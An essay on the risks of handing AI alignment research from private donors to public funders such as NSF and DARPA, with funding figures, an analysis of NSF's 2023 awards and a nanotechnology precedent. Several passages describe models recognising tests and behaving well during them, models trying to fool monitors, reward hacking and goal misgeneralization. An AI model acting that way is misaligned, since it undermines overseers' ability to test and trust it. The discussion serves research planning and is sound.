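# Risks of Handing AI Safety Research to Public Funders Too Early

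## What a handover is and how public research grants work

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. A few private donors paid for most of the early work. Governments now fund some alignment research too, through research agencies such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and newer bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A handover happens when a line of research that started on private money comes to depend mainly on public grants. Handovers are common in science. The worry is that they will come too early in this field, because some lines of alignment research do not yet have agreed methods or tests of success, and public grant systems rely heavily on both.

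### Mature and immature lines of research

Developers train current models partly on feedback, meaning judgments about which answers are good. This works as long as whoever gives the feedback can tell good answers from bad ones. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview with a former chief scientist of AISI, describes a threshold below which people can usually spot and correct a model's mistakes. Above it, models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors, and nobody has a strong argument that the companies' present plans will work there. So alignment researchers are partly preparing for conditions they cannot yet observe, which makes it hard to know whether they are making progress.

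How hard depends on the line of research. Robustness testing is at the easy end. A researcher takes, say, an image classifier, alters each test picture by no more than a fixed amount, and counts how many pictures the classifier still labels correctly. Two groups that disagree about everything else can run the same attack on the same pictures and compare percentages. A reviewer who has never met either group can judge whether a proposal is likely to raise the number. (Whether the number tells anyone much about far more capable systems is a separate argument.)

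Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, is by contrast an immature research line, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the problem, the methods or what counts as progress. One of its questions is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, turned from public outreach to this kind of mathematics in 2013, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field up to June 2026. MIRI's researchers could prove theorems that other mathematicians could check, but they had no agreed way to tell whether a given theorem brought anyone closer to a safe system.

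Much alignment work is somewhere in between, and funders face the same difficulty. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, contrast it with environmental work, where donors can look at water quality or carbon emissions. Donors trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened have to rely on indirect signs, and which signs they choose depends on what they already believe about AI.

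### Who has paid, and who pays now

MIRI began in 2000 under another name and turned to the risks of advanced AI in 2005. A small group of private donors sustained it. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly spends the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, started making grants in the area. Campos and Schiff report that its grants to the field had reached $330 million by 2023. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

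One of those early grants would probably not have won a public competition. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for safety careers. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people.

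Coefficient Giving is still the largest funder by a wide margin. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (such as training and fellowships) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Counting only grants for technical safety research, the 2025 total was $157 million. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026 under the broader definition. For the other private funders, the best source is the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose numbers are often best guesses. Its 2026 estimate for Longview Philanthropy, for example, comes from doubling a half-year figure.

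Public funding is harder to measure. Britain publishes the clearest figure. DSIT (2025), the science department's budget plan, gives AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million but doesn't specify the period. That money also pays for testing new models and developing technical standards, so outside researchers will receive only part of it. The US publishes no comparable figure. NSF's web page *Super Intelligence* reports over $700 million a year for AI of every kind, without a separate figure for alignment.

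| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn, on track | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m, estimate | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m, estimate | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m, planned | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m, planned | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
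| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m, estimate | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| AISI (financial years) | £66m | £60m, before the extra £120m | DSIT, HM Treasury |
| NSF | no separate figure | no separate figure | NSF |

Including a few smaller funders, the private total for 2026 is roughly $1.8 billion, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

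These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in *A genealogy of AI safety* that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset itemises about $335 million in grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, but Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that in 2025. The dataset also lists the £100 million that launched AISI's predecessor alongside ordinary research grants. The paper is probably right that the number of governments funding the field has grown quickly, with Canada, Australia and the EU joining in, but private funding is much larger.

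Some researchers have moved the other way, from public to private funding. Irving and several members of AISI's alignment team left to start Resolution, a private nonprofit for theoretical alignment research. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for it, about two years of AISI's planned budget before the October increase. So nobody is currently handing the whole field to public funders. The open questions are whether to hand over particular lines of research and what happens if private funding runs out.

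### The steps of a public grant

NSF grants to university groups depend on a budget that Congress votes on each year. In January 2026 Congress passed a nearly flat budget after the White House had proposed cutting basic and applied research by 37% (*Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding*, Physics Today, 2026). Britain plans further ahead, but DSIT calls its four-year figures a guide and keeps the right to move money away from funding calls that attract few applicants.

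The agency then publishes a call for proposals, which sets out what the agency will pay for, who may apply and how it will judge applications. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme used one. AISI's Challenge Fund, a smaller British example, offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as AI misuse and failures in critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

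At NSF the formal applicant is normally an institution, and its research office submits the proposal and takes on the legal duties. The office also has to keep up with the rules. In the autumn of 2025 alone, the University of California, San Francisco notified its researchers of a new certification on foreign talent programmes and a requirement for research-security training before submission. Some alignment researchers work alone and have no such office.

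The proposal then goes to peer review. Other researchers score it on intellectual merit (what it would add to knowledge) and broader impacts (what good it would do for society). NSF used to require at least three outside reviews for most grants. In December 2025 it lowered the minimum to two, and in some cases only one reviewer has to come from outside the agency, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs*. The policy text in the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process* encourages staff to arrange reviews "at the minimum level necessary" to reach two, and gives workload and backlogs as the reason. NSF does have fewer staff to do this work, at 65% of the level a year earlier, according to Cobb (2026) in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*.

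Traditionally a panel of reviewers would then meet, argue about the proposals and rank them. The new rules make panels optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. NSF's biology directorate, for example, uses panel discussions for proposals whose scores vary, according to the biologists' federation FASEB. This matters for immature lines of research because their proposals are the most likely to split reviewers, and when there are only two reviews and no meeting, one hostile review makes up half the evidence.

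Officials decide which proposals to fund, with advice from reviewers. A programme officer reads the reviews, weighs them against the budget and the other proposals, and recommends an award or a rejection to a more senior official. The officer has some discretion to back a proposal that reviewers disliked. That discretion may shrink or change, because NSF's governing board wants the agency to build its awards as a single portfolio with "strategic alignment with national priorities", according to NSF's announcement.

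An award comes with a contract. The agency pays the university, which hires the staff and keeps a share for overheads. The researchers report on progress each year, and they need permission to change the project's aims substantially. When the grant runs out, they can apply for a renewal in competition with other applicants.

A major reason to want a handover is that public funders can renew grants. Mark Raizen, a physicist in Texas who works mostly on foundation money, finds federal applications very frustrating. But he told Physics Today that federal agencies will renew funding for good work, whereas foundations "don't fund continuously".

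### Private grants and programme directors

A private grant can skip nearly all of this. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation used no call for proposals, panel or ranking when it approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation with the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

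Private funders also have weaknesses. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, so researchers its staff don't know about are less likely to be funded. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, does not respond to most proposals, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, whereas the NSF sends reviews even to applicants it rejects. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, has posted no grant updates since early 2024.

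Governments can also fund research in a way that looks much more like private funding. At DARPA, the US defence research agency, and at ARIA, its younger British counterpart, a programme director has personal authority to choose projects, change them midway and stop them. Some of the complaints about public funding are really about decisions by committee, which public funding doesn't require.

### Handover, co-funding and "too early"

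In most sciences a handover is expected, with foundations paying for risky first steps and the state taking over once there are early results. "Researchers need a proof of principle before their work is viable for federal funding," Cynthia Friend of the Kavli Foundation, a science philanthropy, told Physics Today. Foundations and other nonprofits supplied only about 15% of the money for basic and applied research at US universities and nonprofit institutes in 2023. Alignment research is unusual in how much it has grown with private donors as its main funders.

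Co-funding differs from a handover because the private money stays. The Alignment Project, a grant fund that AISI leads, has had backing from the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and companies including Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI later committed another $7.5 million, as described in its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. If the public funder cancels, co-funded work shrinks, while work that has been handed over mostly stops. Co-funding can also turn into a handover without anyone choosing it, if private donors move their money elsewhere once a government starts funding the work, which economists call crowding out.

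A handover comes too early if it happens before a line of research has agreed tests of success, enough qualified reviewers, and a second source of money. Robustness testing has agreed tests and enough reviewers, and both military and civilian agencies have paid for it. Agent foundations clearly lacks agreed tests. It probably lacks enough reviewers too, since the wider field grew up without university programmes or standard credentials, as Campos and Schiff describe, and published much of its work on forums with no formal peer review. A funder could struggle to find two outside reviewers who understand an agent foundations proposal and are not friends of the applicant.

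Privately funded groups need a second source of money just as much. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022. It had paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants when the exchange collapsed that November, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, and some recipients had to give money back. The research group FAR.AI is in a safer position because it has several funders. They committed over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

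People who worry about early handovers have five main concerns. Officials may word their calls for proposals so narrowly that only the parts of the problem that fit existing categories qualify. Reviewers from established fields may mark down methods they do not recognise. The money may arrive after the research plan is out of date. A new government may redirect or cancel a programme for reasons unrelated to its results. And researchers may leave unconventional lines of work, the ones most established researchers in nearby fields would not fund, before anyone finds out whether the ideas were any good.

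## How the wording of a call changes what researchers study

Officials shape a research programme before any reviewer reads a proposal, because they write the call. They can rarely choose topics freely, since an official who wants to fund work on a new problem has to explain to superiors, and eventually to Congress, why that problem is the agency's business. NSF's legal mission is to promote the progress of science, advance health, prosperity and welfare, and secure the national defence. An official can fit almost anything under that, including research on the risk that a future AI system will pursue goals nobody gave it. But work on safer cars, hospitals and power grids is easier to defend, because everyone who approves the budget is already familiar with harms such as car crashes.

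The official then has to describe the problem in a call for proposals. Broad wording lets in more researchers, many of whom will be working on something else, while narrow wording can shut out those who do not yet know how to describe their problem in the required terms. A call that defines its topic loosely but has strict rules about what a proposal must contain can do both.

Researchers look for the overlap between the call and what they already do. A control engineer with ten years of work on autopilots will not drop it for a three-year grant. The engineer will describe the autopilot work as AI safety, usually quite honestly, since by the call's definition it is. (Scientists did much the same when governments started paying for nanotechnology.)

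Researchers who win grants hire doctoral students, who learn the subject as their supervisors define it. When officials need reviewers for the next round, the previous winners are the obvious experts. After a few rounds, a newcomer with a different idea of the problem may face reviewers who all learned the subject through the earlier awards.

### What NSF asked for

In February 2023 NSF opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with $20 million planned over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of that for research on how to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems, and listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, was the third partner.

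This case shows what can happen to private safety money when a public agency runs the competition. NSF managed the peer review and chose the winners. The two private partners could observe the process and read the proposals and anonymised reviews, but their staff could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. Because this was co-funding, it is not evidence of what happens when private donors leave.

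NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed five notions of safety: robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events, safe generalisation to unfamiliar settings and reliability under human error. All five concern a system that fails at its task, though NSF added that the list was not exhaustive. But the call also listed behaviours that developers must prevent, including "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a concise definition of misalignment. NSF also invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models to find behaviour that outside tests would miss, which many alignment researchers want to do.

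So the topic was open to alignment researchers. The narrowing came from the rules for proposals. Every proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF returned without review any that lacked one:

- **Components:** the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** a plain-language case for a safety plan covering the whole system, based on either mathematics with error bounds or measurement.
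- **Safety Plan:** the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, and techniques for establishing how far it has the safety properties.
- **Validation:** a plan to demonstrate the guarantees through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual systems.

Larger projects also had to include an experiment on an actual learning system.

These demands are sensible for a self-driving car. An engineer can specify that the car must stay a metre away from pedestrians, assume a range of road surfaces and sensor errors, simulate how often the car breaks the rule, and then run a trial on a small vehicle. The demands are harder to meet for an applicant who worries that a language model trained to be helpful might learn to deceive its users, because nobody knows how to write "does what its designers intend" as a property with error bounds. The applicant could take the empirical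 route and count how often the model deceives people in tests. But part of the worry is that a capable model might recognise a test and behave well during it, so a low count would establish very little. Applicants in agent foundations would have had an even harder time, since much of that work involves no learning system to describe.

NSF's grantees later ran into the same obstacle. In February 2025 they met with other researchers in Philadelphia to compare results. In *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no analytical form. The participants could not agree on one definition of safety, so they grouped their definitions by whether the danger lay in the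 state of the system, in an attacker or in the system's dealings with people. A system with the wrong goals has no obvious place in that scheme, although the participants thought that a model that gives a correct prediction for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe.

NSF's exclusions were better for alignment researchers. The agency ruled out proposals that would make systems safer mainly as a side effect of making them more accurate. That is a good rule against dilution (growth in work that carries a field's name without addressing its problem), because researchers could otherwise present much ordinary AI work as safety research. NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries.

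### What NSF funded

NSF announced 11 first-round projects, worth $10.9 million, with a one-paragraph summary of each. The table sorts them by the main problem in the summary. A project counts as misalignment work if it concerns a system departing from what its designers intend, and as reliability work if it concerns a system failing, through error or unfamiliar conditions, at a task whose goal nobody disputes. Several projects involve reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by rewards.

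| Universities | Problem in NSF's summary | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike the training data | Reliability |
| Princeton | Monitoring robots and intervening when needed | Reliability |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Running power systems through rare events | Reliability |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning | Reliability |
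| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning under precise safety constraints | Reliability |
| Harvard | Checks and fail-safes for generative AI | Misalignment |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Adapting to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles | Reliability |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Balancing risk against learning in unknown environments | Reliability |
| Virginia | Finding rare scenarios in which self-driving software fails | Reliability |
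| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Assessing autonomous systems in uncertain environments | Reliability |
| UCLA, Illinois | Checking and constraining AI that generates sequences | Reliability |

That makes ten projects on reliability and one on misalignment, though two of the classifications are debatable. The Harvard project, counted here as misalignment, has a title that covers generative AI safety "near and long term", and the team aims to provide assurance that systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. A stricter reader could call that reliability too, which would make the count eleven to zero. The UCLA and Illinois team mentions aligning AI with human values, but in the same sentence it promises fewer unexpected failures, less discrimination and more public trust. A more generous reader could count that project as misalignment, which would make it nine to two. The labels are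 based on press summaries, so the full proposals might change one or two of them, but it would take many errors to change the overall picture.

Only those two summaries concern AI that generates text or other sequences, even though NSF published the call three months after ChatGPT's release. At least five of the others are about cars, robots, aircraft or power grids. The abstract of the Nebraska project, in Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards to avoid.

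The second round seems to have gone the same way. A Purdue project tests and repairs the software of self-driving vehicles in near-collisions, according to CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems. University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* describes an award of nearly $1.5 million for robots that help older people live at home. A third award gave $400,000 to an aerospace engineer whose tools include control theory and formal methods, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. All three are reliability work by the same rule, but NSF expected about nine awards, so three are too few for a proper count. The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as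 archived, though some of the projects run until 2027.

There is decent evidence that applicants adapted their existing work. Alur and colleagues report that most grantees came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines run by software) or formal methods. The Illinois project's "data-enabled Simplex", for example, extends Simplex, a control design from the 1990s, and the University of Illinois notes that one of the project's partners is a former member of its leader's lab. NSF's presentation of the programme encouraged this. Federal News Network described it as an attempt to bring to software the safety principles that engineers learned from bridges and airplanes.

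None of this proves that the wording caused the result. Alignment researchers may have applied and been rejected, or they may never have applied. Outsiders can't tell which, because NSF keeps rejected proposals confidential. Open Philanthropy could tell, because it had access to the proposals.

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy ran its own selection and recommended $14.5 million in grants under the title *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. A year later, it put its logo on an NSF call in which only four words were about misalignment. It may have thought reliability research was worth funding in its own right, or it may have accepted the wording to get NSF involved.

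NSF's ordinary grants offer another comparison. AI Analytics' *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* reproduces the record of one such grant, to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, for a project on what developers assume about people's preferences when they train models on human feedback. This is clearly alignment research, and it was funded through Robust Intelligence, a standing NSF programme on the core algorithms of AI. NSF therefore funds alignment work in at least some cases, which suggests that the ten-to-one result had more to do with the special call's requirements, or the researchers it attracted, than with any general hostility at the agency.

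The Philadelphia workshop also gives an early look at how awards start to define a field. The University of Pennsylvania, whose robotics lab had a part in two of the first awards (Mallon 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*), hosted the meeting. The organisers knew that their grantees came from a few fields, so they also invited specialists in learning theory and language models. The resulting agenda goes well beyond robots, to chatbots, AI agents and models that reason at length. But none of the nine representative research problems in the summary is about whether a system has acquired goals its designers did not intend, and interpretability is listed as a way to defend models against attacks. The report makes the case for a new government research programme on AI safety, and if officials write one, this agenda will be an obvious starting point.

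### "Trustworthy AI" as a label

US officials often classify AI safety research as trustworthy AI, a broad label covering reliability, fairness, privacy, security and explainability. The worry is that a programme can grow, and its researchers can all report progress on trustworthy AI, while hardly any of them work on misaligned goals.

The best numbers are in *Trust Issues*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation's analysts drew a random sample of 100 grants a year from NSF's computing directorate for 2018 to 2022, read the titles and abstracts, excluded grants unrelated to AI, and sorted the rest by hand. Between 10% and 15% of the AI money went to trustworthy AI, with no clear trend over the five years. Robustness got about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy rose from under 1% to 5% or 6%, for reasons the analysts could not identify.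 They warn that the sorting depended heavily on individual judgement.

National AI strategies had emphasised trustworthiness since 2016, but the overall share of grants barely moved. Official enthusiasm for a label evidently changes little by itself. Calls with money attached might change more, but at the time NSF's dedicated programmes came to about $20 million a year out of nearly $800 million for AI.

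However, the analysis can't show how much of the money went to alignment, because it has no alignment category. A grant to study misaligned goals would presumably be counted under "robustness/safety", along with research on image classifiers that fail in fog. If grant counts combine the two, officials who rely on them can't tell when one displaces the other.

Research under the label "trustworthy AI" can still cover standard alignment topics. The projects in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include one on preventing reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and one on scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check.

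Private funders also narrow their calls. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) put formal verification out of scope "for now", which would have excluded some of the people NSF was funding. That did little harm, since those people could go to NSF, and someone whose work did not suit NSF could try Schmidt. A narrow call becomes a serious problem, rather than a nuisance, when there is only one funder. Once a research line has been handed over to a public agency, work that falls outside the agency's definition may have no other source of funding. The problem gets worse if politicians then order the agency to change its vocabulary.

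### AI Forge

In June 2026 NSF joined DARPA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office for AI testing and standards, to launch AI Forge. The programme's guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge*, contains 15 research challenges in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). The White House had named these three areas in its AI Action Plan a year earlier. Officials then agreed on the challenges with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. Universities will lead the research, but NSF does not list them among those who agreed on the challenges.

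DARPA gives a military justification from the first page. It argues that AI is moving into "warfighting functions" and that companies neglect the resulting problems because solving them brings no quick commercial return. The civilian researchers in Philadelphia had made nearly the same argument about safety in general.

DARPA defines interpretability much more broadly than Alur and colleagues do. These researchers describe it as understanding how a neural network works internally, while DARPA defines it as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. DARPA's interpretability challenges include tracing failures without access to the model's internals and judging the results of AI systems that do science, so a team could win interpretability funding without looking inside a model. However, DARPA's first challenge is to establish which internal mechanisms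 cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, and few interpretability researchers would object to that.

The term "AI control" has shifted further. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, gave it its usual research meaning: methods that prevent a disaster even if the model is deliberately trying to get around them. DARPA uses it for techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is very close to a definition of alignment. Alignment is the attempt to give a model the right goals, and control is the precaution in case that attempt fails. A project to train models to follow instructions better would therefore count as control under DARPA's definition but not under Greenblatt's.

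Several of the challenges are closer to alignment researchers' concerns than the headings suggest. DARPA attributes many AI failures to "goal misspecification", in which the training objective does not capture what people wanted. In its challenge on sandboxes (sealed-off environments that limit what an AI agent can do), DARPA assumes that the agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's. Other passages cover testing for deception and goal drift, agents that learn to recognise a test, and keeping control of "future, more capable AI systems".

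The military programme gives misaligned goals far more room than Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. This counts against the view that public funders always pull safety research toward near-term reliability, since a military programme should then have shown a stronger pull. The three-year gap between the programmes probably explains part of the difference, because officials and companies had by then seen much more capable models. The difference also suggests that agencies can adopt alignment ideas once researchers have made them concrete enough to write into a challenge, which is an argument for waiting until they have.

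DARPA changed the meaning of one of the ideas it borrowed. It describes "goal misgeneralization" as a learned capability that works in training and then fails badly in a new situation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used the term for nearly the opposite case, in which an agent remains capable but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully past obstacles to the far end, ignoring the coin. Alignment researchers worry about this kind of failure, whereas an agent that can no longer play well in a new level has a familiar robustness problem. Under DARPA's wording, an applicant could take money to study the alignment problem and work entirely on robustness.

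DARPA's conditions pull research toward military use most strongly. It wants ways to correct an agent while it is running, but "without degrading mission performance". It also says that, for systems that keep learning after deployment, "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". Researchers can get money to make such systems more secure, but a researcher who suspects that nobody should deploy them yet would struggle to find a challenge to apply under.

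Projects will last up to a year, with budgets from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems offered at most $1.5 million, but for up to four years. A one-year project suits a team that already has methods and staff, but leaves little time to work out what the problem is. When DARPA asked US universities in June to describe their capabilities, it accepted one response from each, authorised by a vice president for research or equivalent, so a central office decided how to present the university's researchers. Independent alignment groups cannot lead projects, though they might join a university's team.

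DARPA received nearly 130 responses. A nonprofit will run the forum that selects and manages projects, and NSF expected the forum to launch in the summer. In October 2026 DARPA's programme page still showed no awards, so nobody can yet sort AI Forge projects the way the table above sorts NSF's. DARPA intends to revise the challenges every six months, and the misgeneralisation passage would be a good one to revise first.

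### How far money moves scientists

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how strongly targeted money pulls researchers toward new topics. The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, lets scientists propose their own topics but also issues calls on topics it chooses. Myers measured how scientists' decisions to apply to these calls varied with the money on offer and with how far the call was from their earlier work. He found that it took a lot of money to get scientists to change topics even slightly. The extra cost might still be worth paying, because the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists.

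If AI researchers are similar, a call mostly selects people whose work is already close to its wording. That fits NSF's first round well. The awards averaged about $1 million per project, often split between universities, and went largely to control engineers who continued to do control engineering. Selection of this kind also makes it less plausible that established alignment researchers would abandon their questions for a grant on something else, since they're more likely to keep their questions and not get the grant.

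That is not reassuring if private funding has gone by then. Funding could also redirect alignment theorists more easily than the medical scientists in Myers's data, whose laboratories, equipment and trained staff make switching expensive. An alignment theorist may need only a computer and a few months of reading. New doctoral students have little existing work to leave, so if ten of every eleven funded positions are in reliability, most of them will go there without anyone having changed their mind.

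### Whether reliability work helps alignment later

A good counterargument is that reliability research may produce the methods and people that alignment will need. In the Simplex design behind the Illinois project, a powerful but untrusted controller flies the aircraft while a simple, well-understood one stands by. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state, and the simple controller takes over if the aircraft gets too close to an unsafe state. Greenblatt and colleagues developed a similar approach for language models, in which a weaker, trusted model checks the work of a stronger model that might be working against its users. Wisconsin's methods for detecting unfamiliar data could also help, since a monitor has to detect when a case is too unfamiliar for it to judge reliably.

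The analogy might fail in two ways. Nobody can specify which of a coding agent's possible outputs are safe, as engineers can for an aircraft's combinations of speed, height and angle. A misaligned model might also try to fool the monitor, which a badly trained autopilot does not do. Reliability methods will carry over to the extent that researchers can solve or get around these two problems, and it isn't yet clear how much of the original method would remain.

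The argument about people is probably stronger. Someone who has spent five years on proofs about learning systems can pick up alignment problems faster than someone starting from nothing. They can also review proposals, and immature lines of research badly need reviewers. A little over a year after the first awards, grantees at the Philadelphia workshop were discussing AI agents and attacks on language models. But the organisers had invited many of the language model specialists because the grantees came from other fields, so the agenda is weak evidence that the grantees themselves had moved into these topics.

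NSF has the names of applicants who narrowly missed an award, so it could compare their later publications with the winners'. If winners or their students took up research on misaligned goals more often, the programme would have drawn researchers into alignment. Testing the methods would be even cheaper. Researchers could deliberately train a model to pursue a hidden goal and check whether a monitor from one of the funded projects catches more than a simple baseline does. If the monitors fail, and the students of 2023 are still working on cars and power grids in 2028, NSF will have paid for useful engineering that did very little for alignment.

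## Nanotechnology as a precedent

Critics of early public funding, among them Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, cite nanotechnology as a warning. In the usual account, the engineer Eric Drexler used the word to mean machines that build things atom by atom. His idea inspired the US government to launch a national programme, but chemists and materials scientists spent the money on work they were doing anyway. This account is partly true, but Drexler's line of research had trouble growing long before the programme existed, and it did eventually receive federal money.

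### One word for two subjects

Drexler set out the idea in a 1981 paper and reached a mass audience with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Many people credit the book with introducing the word "nanotechnology", but *Notes toward a Nanotech Timeline* (Kaiser, 2006) reports that a Japanese researcher had used it in the mid-1970s. Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and bond them to a growing object a few atoms at a time. Enough of them could in principle build almost any stable structure without a misplaced atom. Supporters now call this molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing.

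President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and its officials defined the subject by size. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) describes nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials can behave differently from both single atoms and bulk matter. A nanometre is about ten hydrogen atoms wide. Clear sunscreen and stain-resistant clothing qualify under this definition, although neither is made by positioning individual atoms.

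Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for the initiative between fiscal years 2001 and 2015. Annual funding grew fourfold to a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010, then fell to about $1.5 billion. The initiative coordinates federal agencies and awards no grants itself (National Research Council, *A Matter of Size*, 2006), so no central office decided how to spend the money. Federal agencies had been paying for nanoscale research for more than a decade before 2000, so some of the money presumably went to work that the government would have funded anyway.

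The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, argued in 2004 that Congress thought it was funding his version of nanotechnology. One congressman looked forward to "an age of self-replication", and the White House website described building parts atom by atom. These statements are decent evidence that Drexler's vision helped win support for the programme, but weaker evidence of what Congress meant to fund, because politicians often praise the most exciting possible result of research that they expect to be fairly ordinary.

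The physicist Richard Jones, replying to a later article in The New Atlantis, called the story of a hijacked programme misleading at almost every point. He estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the US, and said the American quarrel was irrelevant elsewhere. If the quarrel had held Drexler's idea back, one might expect the idea to have done better in Europe or Asia. This comparison is useful but imperfect, since many countries set up programmes after the American one and may have copied its definition of nanotechnology.

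### What happened to the study in the 2003 law

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act wrote parts of the initiative into law. According to Drexler's own account, reposted on a blog as *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), an earlier House version also ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically possible. In the final law, Congress instead asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly." In self-assembly, molecules drift together and settle into a stable pattern without a machine placing them, as water molecules do when they freeze into crystals.

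Lobbyists influenced the change. According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the trade group for mainstream nanotechnology companies, told a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The group's president nonetheless mocked bloggers for believing in "some devious cabal". The magazine concluded that the new wording had made the study useless, because chemists had already achieved self-assembly.

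The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had to carry out the study, and its committee quickly found self-assembly feasible for making both materials and devices. The committee then chose to examine the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. It discussed Drexler's proposals at some length, although his supporters did not get the timeline and research agenda that the House version would have requested if the idea proved sound.

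The substitution looks even odder in hindsight. Jones noted that by about 2010 Drexler was pointing to structures made of folded DNA, which rely on self-assembly, as the way forward. Drexler's 2015 talk to a federal workshop, *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, was about positioning a range of molecular components. A funder that committed to one assembler design in 2003 might have backed a route its inventor soon stopped emphasising, which is a danger with any immature line of research.

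### The dispute with Smalley and the 2006 review

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that assemblers faced two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a reaction, an assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction site, but its manipulators would also be made of atoms, and there would be no room for enough manipulators. An atom that had bonded to a manipulator might also fail to come off at the right moment.

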